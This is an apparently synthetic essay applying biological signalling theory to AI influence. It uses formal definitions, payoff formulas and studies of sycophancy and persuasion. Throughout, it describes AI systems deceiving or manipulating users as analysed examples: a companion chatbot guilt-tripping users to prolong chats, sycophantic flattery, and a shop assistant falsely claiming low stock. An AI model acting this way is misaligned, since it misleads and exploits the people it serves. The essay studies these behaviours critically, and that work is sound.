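# Telling honest signals from manipulation when AI systems influence what people believe

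## What biologists mean by a signal, and how AI systems come to send them

Signalling theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies communication between organisms, such as alarm calls, courtship displays, threats and the bright colours of poisonous insects. Since the 1970s, biologists have debated why animals with differing interests send each other reliable signals when false ones would often benefit the sender more. They have several criteria for telling signals that inform the receiver from signals that exploit it, and none of them depends on what the sender intended.

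AI researchers have taken an interest for that reason. Chatbots change what people believe, and researchers disagree about whether language models, the systems behind them, have intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compares their position to that of people who study animal behaviour, and adopts a functional account from that field, which defines deception by its effects.

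### Sender, receiver, signal and cue

A male firefly flashes pulses of light as he flies. A female sees them and answers with her own pulses, and he flies towards her. Stegmann (2013), in *Introduction*, opens a primer on animal communication with this exchange. At first the male is the sender, who produces the display, and the female is the receiver, whose behaviour it changes. When she flashes back, the roles reverse.

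John Maynard Smith and David Harper gave the usual definition of a signal in their 2003 book *Animal Signals*: "any act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms", provided that it evolved because of that effect and that it works because the receiver's response has evolved too. A firefly's flash meets both conditions, because flashing brings a male mates and answering the right flash brings a female a mate of her own species.

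A cue is something a receiver learns from although the sender did not produce it for that purpose. Stegmann gives an example in which one feature of a signal is a cue. Rattlesnakes probably evolved their rattle to warn off predators, so the rattle is a signal that the snake is venomous. In Pacific rattlesnakes, the click rate also rises with body temperature, which makes it a cue to how warm the snake is. California ground squirrels grow more vigilant when they hear a warm snake, which is quicker and more dangerous than a cold one.

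Biologists call a signal honest, or reliable, when it is consistently correlated with some fact that the receiver benefits from knowing, whether or not the sender is sincere. Stegmann gives an invented example of red deer stags, which compete for females partly by roaring. Suppose that half of all rivals are strong, and that strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak ones 5% of the time. When a stag hears frequent roaring, the chance that his rival is weak falls from 50% to (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 6%. If weak stags roared as often as strong ones, the chance would stay at 50% and the roaring would be useless to the listener.

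### Two questions that separate communication, cue and coercion

Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues point out in *How do communication systems emerge?* that a signal and the response to it depend on each other. Considering the two separately gives a table based on two yes-or-no questions. Smit (2016) restates this table with animal examples in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*. Here "selection" includes training and learning as well as natural selection, and the AI examples are illustrations.

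| Did selection shape the action to affect the receiver? | Did selection shape the reaction to respond to that action? | Name | Animal example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Communication | A firefly's flash | An assistant flags doubtful answers because training rewarded it for doing so, and users have learned to check the answers it flags |
| No | Yes | Cue | The height of a predator | Odd turns of phrase give AI-written text away to readers who have learned to spot them |
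| Yes | No | Coercion | A push | A companion chatbot, after training to prolong conversations, makes a user feel guilty for leaving |
| No | No | None | One animal stumbles into another | An outage cuts a chat short and the user goes to bed early |

Guilt belongs in the coercion row even though something certainly shaped the human capacity for it, because coercion includes cases where the reaction exists for some other purpose. Thom Scott-Phillips made this point about coercion in an exchange with the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, printed with Sperber (2015), *Key notions in the study of communication*. For example, birds avoid the wing pattern of the poisonous monarch butterfly, and the viceroy butterfly, which has nearly the same pattern, benefits from a reaction that evolved in response to monarchs. An AI system that makes a user feel guilty for leaving likewise uses a reaction that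 evolved for friendships. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) lists other tactics of this kind that a language model might use on a person, including charm, peer pressure and the threat to withdraw from the conversation.

Sperber would rather call this row "manipulation", because such cases work by feeding a mental mechanism the wrong input, and "coercion" suggests bodily force. He has a point about ordinary usage, but the main views of honest influence disagree about the word "manipulation", so it helps to keep the biologists' term, "coercion", here. It is harder to set aside his other remark, that manipulation and signalling lie on a continuum because a person can express a real emotion and exaggerate it.

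### Payoffs, partial conflict and stability

The roaring stags have a partial conflict of interest. Both benefit from avoiding a fight whose outcome is predictable, and to that extent both gain from an accurate signal. But a weak stag would also gain by passing for a strong one. Biologists measure these gains and losses as payoffs in fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an animal can expect.

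A pattern of behaviour is evolutionarily stable when no rare alternative can displace it once most of the population follows it. Honest signalling can easily fail that test. Smit describes a population in which every threat display truthfully announces an attack and every receiver backs off. An animal that threatens whether or not it plans to attack wins every contest, so animals like it multiply. As these cheats spread, the display becomes a less reliable sign of attack, until receivers that ignore it do better than those that heed it. Earlier ethologists overlooked the problem because they assumed that truthful displays would last for the good of the group.

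Smit concludes that a signalling system is stable only if both sides benefit. In *Signals Are Minimal Causes*, Artiga explains that senders would stop signalling, and receivers would stop listening, if they gained nothing on average. The system can therefore survive a good deal of cheating, provided that receivers still benefit overall from heeding the signal.

Silence can also be stable. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) simulated agents on a grid with scattered food. Each agent had a lamp and could evolve two habits, lighting it over food and moving towards other lamps. The agents would have eaten better with both habits, but communication never appeared in 500 runs of 1,000 generations that began with neither, because each habit is useless without the other. Communication emerged only when the agents started with one of the habits.

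Animal signals seem to have evolved by the same two routes. Dogs bared their teeth to bite before they did it as a threat, so a cue became a signal. Where female birds already preferred red because it indicated edible seeds, males could exploit that preference by growing red feathers, and this coercion could then become a signal.

A language model starts with both halves in place, because it learns from human writing and its readers already react to prose that sounds confident, friendly or scholarly. But people developed those reactions in response to human senders. Until they learn to respond in ways that fit machines, much of the AI prose that training has shaped to please them, even when it is gentle, belongs in the coercion row.

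### Who the sender is, and what stands in for fitness

Kenton and colleagues treat the model as the sender. They count a person's response as a benefit to the model if it lowers the model's loss, the score that training reduces, or raises its reward, the score that training increases. This benefit is easier to measure than an animal's fitness because developers choose the training objective and can read the score. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, set out a similar scheme of sender, receiver, signal, action and benefit. They add time, to cover beliefs that drift from the truth over a long exchange. Like Kenton and colleagues, they make no assumption about intent.

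The developer can also be seen as the sender. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats AI companies as senders that almost always know more than the people trying to interpret them. According to the paper, learning protects people fairly well against large, sustained deception, but smaller deceptions can persist where receivers misjudge how likely they are. A third possible sender is the business that deploys the model, such as a shop with an AI sales assistant. A reply that talks a customer out of a needless purchase may score well in training, help the developer's reputation and lose the shop a sale, so anyone who claims that a message benefits the sender has to specify which sender they mean.

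Training reward is the closest counterpart of fitness, and the parallel is mathematical. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and undergoes an update that makes high-scoring answers more probable. They treat all possible pairs of prompt and answer as a population. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in a pair, such as agreement with the user, and let *ω* be the pair's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait, *ΔT*, is then

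*ΔT* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

as long as the trait belongs to the text itself, so that an update cannot alter it. This is a form of the equation that George Price published in 1970 for changes in gene frequency. In words, a trait becomes more common to the extent that the answers showing it are the ones whose probability grew.

A trait can therefore spread even though nobody rewards it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small open model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarded only correct answers, and put a hint from the user in each prompt. They varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and trained three copies of the model at each setting. They then measured how strongly wrong hints swayed the model's answers. One of the three copies trained at 50% ended up following almost every wrong hint, as did two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. At 10% and 25% the effect stayed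 near zero, as it did without hints. The questions had four options, so a hint that was right 25% of the time was no better than a guess, and the model could gain nothing by following it.

The paper compares this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which also developed floppy ears. Its other comparison, with the long tail of the widowbird, fits less well because males with artificially lengthened tails won more mates, so the tail itself helped. The result matters for the first question in the table because users' reactions had no part in this training. If such a model later agrees with a user's mistake, its agreement is not a signal by Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, though it may read exactly like the flattery of a model that learned to flatter from people's ratings.

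The second stand-in for fitness is user approval, which developers often build into the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the training score. Here receivers do the selecting, much as females do in courtship, but they can approve of answers that don't serve their interests. *Position* (2026) argues that echoing a user's beliefs tends to score well in short evaluations even where it works against the user in the long run. Biologists would call this a partial conflict of interest.

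Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and how much of it comes from preference training is less settled than many accounts suggest. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) finds the evidence mixed, partly because of how sycophancy is measured. Researchers often count how many answers a model changes after a user makes a claim, but that count depends on both how strongly the claim sways the model and how firmly the model held its original answer. Later stages of training change how firmly the model holds its answer far more than how strongly the claim sways it.

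Continued use would shape AI systems more slowly, as companies keep and imitate the models that people come back to. There is little direct evidence of this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users attribute sycophancy to a business decision to keep them engaged, but that is evidence only of what users suspect.

### What stands in for evolution on the human side

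Human genes will not change in time to matter, so learning is the obvious substitute for natural selection. Artiga allows that learning can probably give a response its function too. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, some users acted as receivers who stop responding to a signal. Once they noticed the flattery, they stopped conversing with the system and used it only for practical tasks. Another user wrote that lonely people begin to accept the flattery, which suggests that learning may fail where the receiver wants it.

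Norms can spread a response to people who never had the bad experience that prompted it. For example, a newsroom rule that reporters check every fact an AI system supplies also protects newcomers. Checking tools help too. Software for detecting AI-written text relies on cues, in this case habits of style that reveal a machine wrote it.

### Where the analogy is weakest

Those habits of style also show a gap in the comparison with biological signals. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared text from nine recent models with human writing. They found more rare word sequences in all nine, and more use of lifeless subjects with verbs that normally take a living subject. Both features make text harder to process. Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is increased training on mathematics and code, where the score depends on a correct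 result and no reader has to understand the wording. In support of this, when they trained a model under a penalty for length, its language became less like human language. To the extent that they are right, a growing share of what models write was shaped without any receiver, so the biological definition of a signal does not cover it.

The timing of the benefit also differs. A firefly benefits as soon as its signal attracts a mate, whereas a chatbot in use often gains nothing when a user believes it, because the rewards that shaped its behavior came earlier, in training. Developers also decide what to reward, so training is more like Belyaev's selective breeding of foxes than natural selection. A breeder can stop a trend that natural selection would continue, or maintain one that would otherwise collapse, so arguments from evolutionary stability apply to AI systems only with that reservation.

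Biologists identify a successful signal by what the receiver does, but Sperber points out that much human communication aims only to change what someone thinks. To cover AI influence, the definition has to include changes in belief, which are harder to observe than changes in behaviour.

Biologists and philosophers have proposed five criteria for distinguishing honest influence from manipulation. The first is that influence is honest when receivers gain, on average, from heeding it. The second is that influence is manipulative whenever the receiver's false belief benefits the sender. The third, that honesty requires a cost to cheating, developed from Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, the claim that signals are honest because they are costly. The fourth, that honest influence must remain effective once people learn how it works, comes from Richard Dawkins and John Krebs's description of an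 arms race between manipulative senders and resistant receivers. The fifth, a rival to the other four, defines manipulation by how influence acts on the mind, regardless of who benefits. Experimenters can already measure how far a conversation with an AI system moves someone's opinion, but it is much less clear which of the five criteria, if any, they could measure when testing a model.

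## The view that influence is honest when the receiver gains from heeding it

Larger male frogs tend to have deeper croaks, so a female could pick out a large mate by ear. *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) uses this example to explain the definition of a reliable signal. The signal must correlate consistently with some fact about the sender or its surroundings, and receivers must benefit from knowing that fact.

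Biologists can measure the correlation between pitch and size, but it is harder to find out whether size matters to the female. She might prefer deep croaks because they come from older males, and gain nothing from a mate's size. Searcy and Nowicki recommend measuring the benefits directly. If females do better after mating with larger males, but no better after mating with older ones, then size is probably what matters to them.

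### Honest on average

No real signal is perfectly correlated with anything, so the definition needs a threshold. Searcy and Nowicki take their threshold from Johnstone and Grafen (1993) and Kokko (1997). A signal is "honest on average" if it carries enough information, often enough, that the receiver does better by assessing it than by ignoring it. Johnstone and Grafen argued that a stable population can contain several signalling strategies at once, some of them dishonest, and that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

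Kokko (1997), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies of age-dependent sexual advertisement*, modelled males that spread their courtship effort over a lifetime. In some cases a low-quality male advertises more than a high-quality male of the same age, and the strongest display in the population can belong to a low-quality male. A female who trusts the display still gets a better mate on average, because few males are in the age classes where cheating occurs.

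Cheating stops working when it becomes too common, in plants as well as in animals that bluff. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* presents a model in which a plant can gain by falsely warning its neighbours of an attack, because they waste resources on defence and compete less well. The gain lasts only until the neighbours evolve to ignore warnings.

### The value of heeding

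A short formula makes the threshold exact. Let *g* be what a receiver gains by acting on an honest message, *c* what it loses by acting on a deceptive one, and *d* the share of messages that are deceptive. Gains and losses are relative to what would have happened if the receiver had ignored the message. The value of heeding, *V*, is then

*V* = (1 − *d*)*g* − *dc*

Suppose a user gains 10 from a chatbot's good advice and loses 25 from its deceptive advice. If one message in five is deceptive, *V* = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 3, so the user should keep listening. The user loses on average by listening when the share of deceptive messages, *d*, rises above *g*/(*g* + *c*), which here is 10/35, or about 29%.

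That limit depends on the stakes. If a bird loses 1 by fleeing from a false alarm and gains 100 by fleeing from a real hawk, it benefits on average from heeding alarms until more than 99% of them are false. Signals can therefore be "honest on average" even when most are false. This may explain part of a disagreement in the field. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, repeat the standard expectation that receivers will heed a signal only if they benefit on average. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, object that signals need not be honest, "not even on average", to persist. Their claim fits the formula if they mean that most signals in a lasting system can be false, but the two positions conflict if they mean that receivers can go on heeding signals when they lose on average by doing so.

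Whether a receiver gains from heeding a signal depends as much on what it would do without the signal as on the signal's accuracy. McLinn and Stephens (2006), in *What makes information valuable*, gave captive blue jays a choice between two stimuli, one of which led to food. They varied how reliably a third stimulus indicated the right choice and how often each option was correct. A jay should follow the signal only when the signal is right more often than the option that is usually correct. If the signal is right 80% of the time and one option is correct 90% of the time, a jay that follows the signal eats less than one that always picks that option. The birds behaved roughly as predicted, although they sometimes ignored a signal that would have helped them. By the same logic, an AI system that is right 80% of the time could help a novice but mislead an expert with the same text.

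An experiment on financial advice provides a real gain and a real loss for the formula. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index but charged different fees. Once a person had decided how much to invest, one fund paid more than the other whatever the index did. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. That share was 87.2% when a chatbot promoted the better fund and 34.4% when the same chatbot promoted the worse one.

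Good advice raised the share of correct choices by 23.5 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by 29.3. Access to the chatbot would therefore stop helping once it promoted the worse fund in about 45% of cases. These figures include people who had the chatbot and disregarded it, so they measure the value of having the adviser more than the value of following its advice. They also treat every mistake as equally serious, although the fees made some mistakes far more costly than others. Someone who invested 66 units per period lost less than 0.1% of the fund's final value by choosing the worse fund, while someone who invested 15 lost about 26%. A proper estimate of *V* would weight each choice by its cost.

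### What a positive average can hide

In the chatbot example, the average user gains 3 per message although a fifth of the messages are deceptive. Individual users can also fare much better or worse than the average. Suppose that 10% of users are vulnerable, perhaps because they are lonely or in debt, and that 40% of the messages they receive are deceptive. These users lose 4 per message, since 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 25 = −4.

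| Group | Share of users | Deceptive messages | Value of heeding, per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 10% | 40% | −4 |
| Everyone else | 90% | about 18% | about +3.8 |
| All users | 100% | 20% | +3 |

A developer that published only the bottom row of the table would be reporting accurately on a product that harms one user in ten. If animals lost by listening, natural selection would tend to remove the habit, provided that they could tell which senders or situations to avoid. A vulnerable user, however, may have no way of knowing which row applies.

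Sometimes the average also covers several kinds of sender. Chisausky and colleagues describe the anglerfish, which has a lure that resembles the prey of other fish and eats the fish that approach it. Fish have not evolved to avoid the lure because anglerfish are rare compared with the real prey. Approaching things that look like prey therefore benefits fish on average, even though approaching an anglerfish never does. Similarly, if people have learned from good experiences to trust fluent advice in general, one deceptive system can exploit that trust even if its own advice is never worth heeding. Anyone who calculates *V* for an AI system has to specify which system, messages and subject the average covers.

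People's willingness to follow advice is a poor guide to whether they should. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, including 62% of those with the most severe problems. But the people who had discussed personal problems had no better well-being than the control group.

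Luettgau and colleagues then looked for harm that the averages might hide. In each condition, about 6–8% of people had depression or anxiety scores that crossed a clinical threshold or worsened by a clear margin. The similar rates are reassuring, but they would also result if the advice made some people ill and prevented illness in as many others. The trial covered a single conversation with members of the general public, and a filter replaced any reply it judged harmful, so the results provide little evidence about vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot every day.

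A receiver can also gain from heeding a sender that withholds information. Searcy and Nowicki consider an animal that calls when it finds more food than it can eat and stays silent about smaller finds. They count the call as reliable because it still correlates with a large find, even though the other animals would be better off hearing about every meal. A shopping assistant could meet the same standard by recommending decent products and never mentioning cheaper ones. Customers would do better by heeding it than by ignoring it, but worse than if it told them everything relevant. Whether the assistant is honest depends on whether its advice should be compared with silence or with the best message it could have sent.

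### Whose idea of a gain

Biologists measure gains in fitness. For people there are several candidates, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same conversation.

Momentary approval is the easiest measure to collect, and developers already train on it. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people felt worse immediately after discussing a personal problem than after discussing a hobby, but two weeks later the difference had gone. A developer who measured mood only at the end of the chat would conclude that the hobby conversation was better for people. Approval can also be unrelated to influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had people discuss policy with six models. Users rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the others on most qualities, but all six models changed people's views to much the same extent.

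Measuring gain by stated preferences, meaning what people say they want from a system, shows more respect for their own judgement. But influence can change preferences. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that personalised recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online, can shape users' preferences over time as well as adapt to them. A system that changes what someone wants and then supplies it still satisfies that person's stated preferences.

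Later regret avoids some of this, because people have had time to see how things turned out. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days and examined, among other things, whether personalising the model affected how much people regretted what they had disclosed to it. Five days is a short time in which to regret a disclosure. More seriously, people do not regret a deception they never discover, and they often regret good advice that had an unlucky result. Greubel and colleagues removed luck from their experiment by making one fund better in every possible market, but few real decisions include an option that is better whatever happens.

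All of these standards concern only the receiver. Akbulut and colleagues also cite experiments in which sycophantic advice about personal conflicts reduced people's prosocial intentions. Someone who felt vindicated by such advice might never regret the conversation, even if it harmed a partner or friend.

### What people would endorse with the facts in front of them

The remaining candidate is what a person would endorse on reflection. Tarsney (2024) develops this idea in the most detail, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. He calls a person's conditions "semi-ideal" for a question or choice if she has been shown all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the question or choice. He does not require her to reason well or reach the right conclusions, because he wants conditions that researchers could create, at least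 roughly, and then observe.

On this basis, he defines a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and as manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. What she endorses is what she judges appropriate for her actual situation. For example, with full information she would have no reason to look anything up, but she might still endorse looking things up for someone who knows as little as she really does.

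For a yes-or-no question, the distance is easy to calculate. Suppose a woman thinks a medicine has a 30% chance of helping her, but would settle on 60% under semi-ideal conditions, so she starts 30 points away. An advertisement that lowers her estimate to 20% is deceptive by this definition. One that raises it to 95% is also deceptive, because it leaves her 35 points away. One that raises it to 80% is not, because it leaves her only 20 points away, although she is now overconfident. Any rule that compares distances allows some exaggeration aimed at people who start out too sceptical.

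Tarsney's definitions don't require claims about a model's intentions. They also cover misleading statements that are literally true, such as a car maker's boast about a safety award that omits a rival's award from a more credible organisation. They don't require anyone else to decide what is true, but this is also a weakness. Some people would keep a false belief even after seeing all the evidence and taking time to consider it. If a chatbot used sound arguments to talk such a person out of the belief, its statements would be deceptive by Tarsney's definition.

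To test a model directly, researchers would compare people's initial beliefs, their beliefs after reading the model's output, and the beliefs they endorse after a close approximation of semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of work for a single model, and companies can produce customised versions far faster. In 2021, Owain Evans and colleagues suggested a quicker check, in which users ask a truthful model whether a day's independent research would change their minds. Tarsney thinks this is useful but insufficient, since nobody can ask an advertisement questions and many users would not think to ask.

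He instead proposes two safeguards that bring people closer to semi-ideal conditions. One is to build what he calls defensive systems, which are AI models trained to detect misleading statements by other models and attach relevant context to them. These systems could also flag models or organisations that repeatedly mislead people. Developers could train such a system by rewarding it for notes that move readers towards the conclusions people reach after sustained inquiry. This training would be expensive, but developers would need to do it only about once per generation of models.

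The other safeguard, "extreme transparency", would require AI-generated content to disclose the exact version of the model that wrote it, the prompt that produced it and the full unedited output. A reader could then see, for instance, that a campaign had asked for a misleading message or had quoted a fair one selectively. Tarsney expects companies' records to work better than watermarks, which are hard to embed in a few sentences of text. Enforcement would be feasible while a few companies control access to the most capable models, but much harder once anyone can run such a model privately.

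### Deliberative polls as the standard

Political scientists have been creating something close to semi-ideal conditions for decades. In a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues propose using the resulting changes of opinion as a standard for AI influence. People who disagree about how opinion on taxes ought to change may still agree that this is a fair way to change it. This standard also suits questions with no agreed answer, where experiments can't score the accuracy of people's beliefs.

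They took 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design. Then they recruited 4,088 people in the United States. Three quarters discussed one of the topics with one of six models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. For both the political and the chatbot questions, the average shifts after the policy conversations were positively associated with those in the original polls. There was no such association in the travel group, so just talking to a chatbot does not explain the result. The association also held within groups defined by political party and by initial opinion, which partly answers the worry about averages.

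But the conversations with models left the gap between Democrats and Republicans essentially unchanged, whereas deliberation had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more sycophantic than a political opponent would be, but they did not test this. A correlation between average shifts is also a poor measure of their size. If a model pushed people twice as far as deliberation would on every question, its shifts would still correlate perfectly with those in the polls.

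The standard has limits, several of which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to choose the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Old polls lose their value as the facts change, which is why the study left out immigration. A model might also supply a fact that the deliberators never heard, and it would then score badly for being more informative. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls and recommend investigating large differences case by case, especially those that benefit the company that made the model.

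### Misleading people for their own good

If influence is honest whenever it leaves the receiver better off, a model could mislead people for their own good and still count as honest. Tarsney gives the examples of a system that conceals evidence about the side effects of vaccines, so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe, and one that exaggerates the short-term health benefits of exercise. If *V* measures health in the formula for the value of heeding, a deceptive message that improves health adds to the total instead of subtracting from it. A paternalistic liar would therefore score higher on this criterion than an honest adviser whose advice people ignore.

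The best reply is to judge beliefs separately from choices, as Tarsney's two definitions do, instead of judging outcomes alone. A woman who takes up exercise after reading an exaggerated claim may well endorse that choice under semi-ideal conditions, in which case the claim did not manipulate her. But if it left her belief about the short-term benefits further from the one she would hold with the evidence in front of her, it was still deceptive, despite the good result. Tarsney adds the political argument that there is generally no need to trick people into what everyone agrees is good for them, and that where people disagree about what is good, a model that misleads them for their own good will be promoting the values of its developer or regulator.

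This reply does not settle every case. Tarsney allows people to endorse a belief as "rational or otherwise appropriate", and a patient might decide on reflection that an overly hopeful view of an operation was appropriate for her. The definition would then permit a model to encourage that view. Since she has not yet reflected on it, the model would have to predict her answer, and that prediction could again depend on its developer's assumptions.

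Tarsney's safeguards avoid such predictions because they add information and leave the conclusion to the reader. He calls this "minimal paternalism" and concedes that it reduces speakers' freedom to leave things out and listeners' freedom not to hear the other side. He thinks this is acceptable if the notes accompany all AI-generated content and the systems that write them are trained only to be helpful as their users judge it. This training condition would make momentary approval the standard again, unless the people judging helpfulness had first looked into the question themselves. Tarsney suggests that the evaluators who score the notes during training do this.

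## The view that manipulation is a false belief that pays the sender

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, sometimes gives an alarm call when there is no predator nearby, then takes the food that meerkats drop as they flee. Biologists call this functional deception, whether or not the drongo intends to deceive. If influence is manipulative when the sender profits from a false belief, then a paternalistic lie that profits the sender is manipulative even if the false belief also helps the receiver.

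### Searcy and Nowicki's definition

Searcy and Nowicki's book contains the definition that AI researchers have borrowed. As Kenton and colleagues set it out, a signal is deceptive if

1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a sender;
2. the receiver responds in a way that (a) benefits the sender and (b) is appropriate if Y means X; and
3. X is not the case on this occasion.

To meet clause 1, a meerkat has to detect the call, but it doesn't have to think anything about the drongo. Under clause 2(b), the call means "predator" because running is the right response if a predator is coming. Clause 3 requires that meaning to be false, as it is here. Only clause 2(a) concerns anyone's interests, and those are the sender's, so the call can meet the definition whether or not the meerkat loses its food.

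Suppose an online shop's AI assistant tells a customer that only two pairs of the boots she wants are left, when the warehouse holds 200. She buys a pair at once without comparing prices. Hurrying would be appropriate if stock were low, but it isn't, and the shop makes a sale. The message therefore meets every clause if the shop is the sender. If the assistant is the sender, the answer depends on what counts as a benefit to an AI system.

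Kenton and colleagues measure benefit to an AI system by its training loss or reward, so the customer's purchase benefits the assistant if developers rewarded it for completed sales. They suggest a different test for models that have learned a goal other than the one their developers trained for. Researchers could infer the goal from the model's behaviour in situations unlike its training, then ask whether the response serves that goal.

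Kenton and colleagues changed one part of the definition so that what the receiver registers can include the withholding of a signal. Searcy and Nowicki left silence out because deception by silence mostly applies where animals cooperate, and biologists studying fights or courtship don't expect cooperation. People do expect it from an AI assistant. Suppose an out-of-date banner on the shop's website reads "two left", the customer remarks that she had better hurry, and the assistant, which can see the warehouse figure, doesn't correct her. Kenton and colleagues would call that deception if sales raise the assistant's reward.

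The benefit clause also has a practical purpose for them. An untrue statement that brings the model no benefit is an error, and errors have so many causes, including chance, that developers may never eliminate them all. Deception in their sense has one cause that developers control, namely what they reward. White lies count as deception too, since Kenton and colleagues would rather know when a model's statements are untrue, and they expect that models can usually help people without deceiving them. (They define manipulation separately, partly by how the influence works on the person.)

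### Whether the receiver has to lose

The philosopher Brian Skyrms took a different position on white lies in his 2010 book *Signals*. He calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and it benefits the sender "at the expense of the receiver". To judge gain and loss, he compares each party's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the truth for certain. If the boots go up in price the next day, the customer who hurried has saved money, so the assistant's false statement is not deception by his definition.

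Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but they think he misdescribes both parts. On his account, a signal is misleading if it raises the probability of a false state. Their counterexample is a ball hidden under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, so the probability for each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is also empty, so Skyrms has to say that you have been misled, even though you only ruled out a wrong location. Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

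Fallis and Lewis accept an odd result of this correction. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Skyrms treats this as an obvious case of deception. But once the males' responses have adjusted to how common the predators are, the flash indicates only that a female of one genus or the other is there, and doesn't change the odds of which it is. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash misled males when the mimicry began but no longer does. By the same reasoning, "only two left" stops being deceptive once shoppers give it no more weight than it deserves, even if the shop keeps writing it.

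Their objection to Skyrms's idea of benefit matters more for AI. Biologists put benefit into the definition to replace intention: if misleading the receiver pays, selection will reinforce the signal, so it is no accident that the signal keeps occurring. But a signal can pay by Skyrms's standard without selection reinforcing it. In one of Fallis and Lewis's examples, the sender earns 4 from a misleading signal, 0 from one that leads the receiver to act as if it knew the truth, and 12 from one that conveys nothing. It sends them 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4 of the time, so its average payoff in that situation is

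3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5

The misleading signal does better than the truth but worse than the average, so selection would make it rarer. Reinforcement learning likewise compares a false answer only with the other answers the model gives to the same prompt, so the score the full truth would have received is irrelevant if the model never produces it. To find out whether training encouraged a falsehood, an auditor therefore has to compare its score with the scores of the other answers the model actually gives, including vague answers and refusals.

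### Comparing the receiver's belief with the sender's

*AI Deception* formalizes the functional definition as three conditions. A signal is deceptive if (i) the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the sender, immediately or later, directly or indirectly; (ii) the action is rational given what the receiver now believes, allowing for the limits of the receiver's reasoning; and (iii) that belief does not match the sender's own.

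Condition (iii) departs from Searcy and Nowicki, who compare the facts with what the receiver takes the signal to mean. *AI Deception*'s conditions allow the receiver's belief to be true. But when the survey describes deception that builds up over a long exchange, it does compare the receiver's beliefs with the truth.

The table below applies the definitions to four versions of the boots example. In each, the assistant regularly says that two pairs are left, training has rewarded it for sales, and its "belief" is whatever the shop's records show. The customer pays more than she needed to in the first and third versions.

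| Version | Searcy and Nowicki; Kenton and colleagues | Skyrms | *AI Deception* |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 200 pairs, and the records show 200 | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| The same, but the price rises the next day, so hurrying saves her money | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| There are 200 pairs, but the records wrongly show two | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
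| There are two pairs, but the records wrongly show 200 | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |

The third row is awkward for Kenton and colleagues, who included benefit to separate deception from error. Here the assistant only reads out a wrong number, and the error happens to raise sales. The fourth row is awkward for *AI Deception* because the customer ends up with a true belief, but most people would say that a human sales assistant in that position had tried to deceive her and failed.

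Comparing beliefs also requires establishing what the model believes, which is the kind of question functional definitions were meant to avoid. This is easy enough when the model has just read the answer in a stock record, but much harder when the answer comes from training.

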